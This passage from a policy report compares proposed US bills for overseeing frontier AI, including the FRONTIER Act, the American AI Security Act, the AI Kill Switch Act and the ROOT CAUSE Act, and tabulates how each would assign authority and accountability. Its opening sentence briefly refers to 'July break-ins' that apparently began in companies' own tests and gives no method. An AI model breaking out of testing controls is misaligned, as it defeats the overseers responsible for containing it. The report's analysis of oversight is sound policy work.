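The Act covers what happens before a release, so it would probably not have prevented the July break-ins, which began in companies' own tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release, if that activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The two bills would fit together fairly well, with the NSA doing routine reviews and Commerce issuing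 emergency orders.

Responsibility would be less clear. If the NSA missed a danger, Commerce could blame the NSA, and the NSA could reply that Commerce's rules required it to look for something else. Shah's warning about accountability applies here. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring one named official to sign each decision.

The table compares these arrangements on the six tests of ownership.

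| Test | Confirmed director with budget certification | Coordinator paired with CAISI or the NSA | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None | None, unless Congress makes testing compulsory | Can demand access and usually hold back a release until the developer makes changes |
| Money and technical staff | Can press agencies to request more | Gets engineers, and perhaps $100 million a year for CAISI | Uses the NSA's experts |
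| Legal duty to act | Must monitor risks and testify | Must evaluate models, if Congress puts this in law | Must review models, but a late review lets the release proceed |
| Regular information | From agencies | From developers who agree | Before each covered release, but not necessarily about incidents |
| Named head | One confirmed director | Coordinator and head of the technical body share the role | Commerce secretary and NSA director share the role |
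| Survives a new president | Office does, though posts may stay empty | Technical body does if Congress puts it in law; coordinator may not | Yes, though Commerce could delay or weaken the rules |

### What happens if Congress chooses several agencies?

Other bills would give more departments a share of the work. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report covered incidents to Homeland Security, which could fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a November bill, would create a board inside CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to investigate major cyber incidents, including some that involve AI. The board would have no power to regulate, according to ExecutiveGov.

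If all these bills passed, a developer might submit its model to the NSA, follow rules from Commerce, report an incident to Homeland Security and answer questions from CISA's board. Each duty makes sense, but someone would have to make sure the agencies shared information and didn't give contradictory instructions. A White House coordinator would be well suited to that job, because the agencies would already have the power to act.

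None of the bills has passed, and any that haven't by the time this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Such leaders may find it easier to support new duties for agencies they already oversee than a new department that another committee might oversee.
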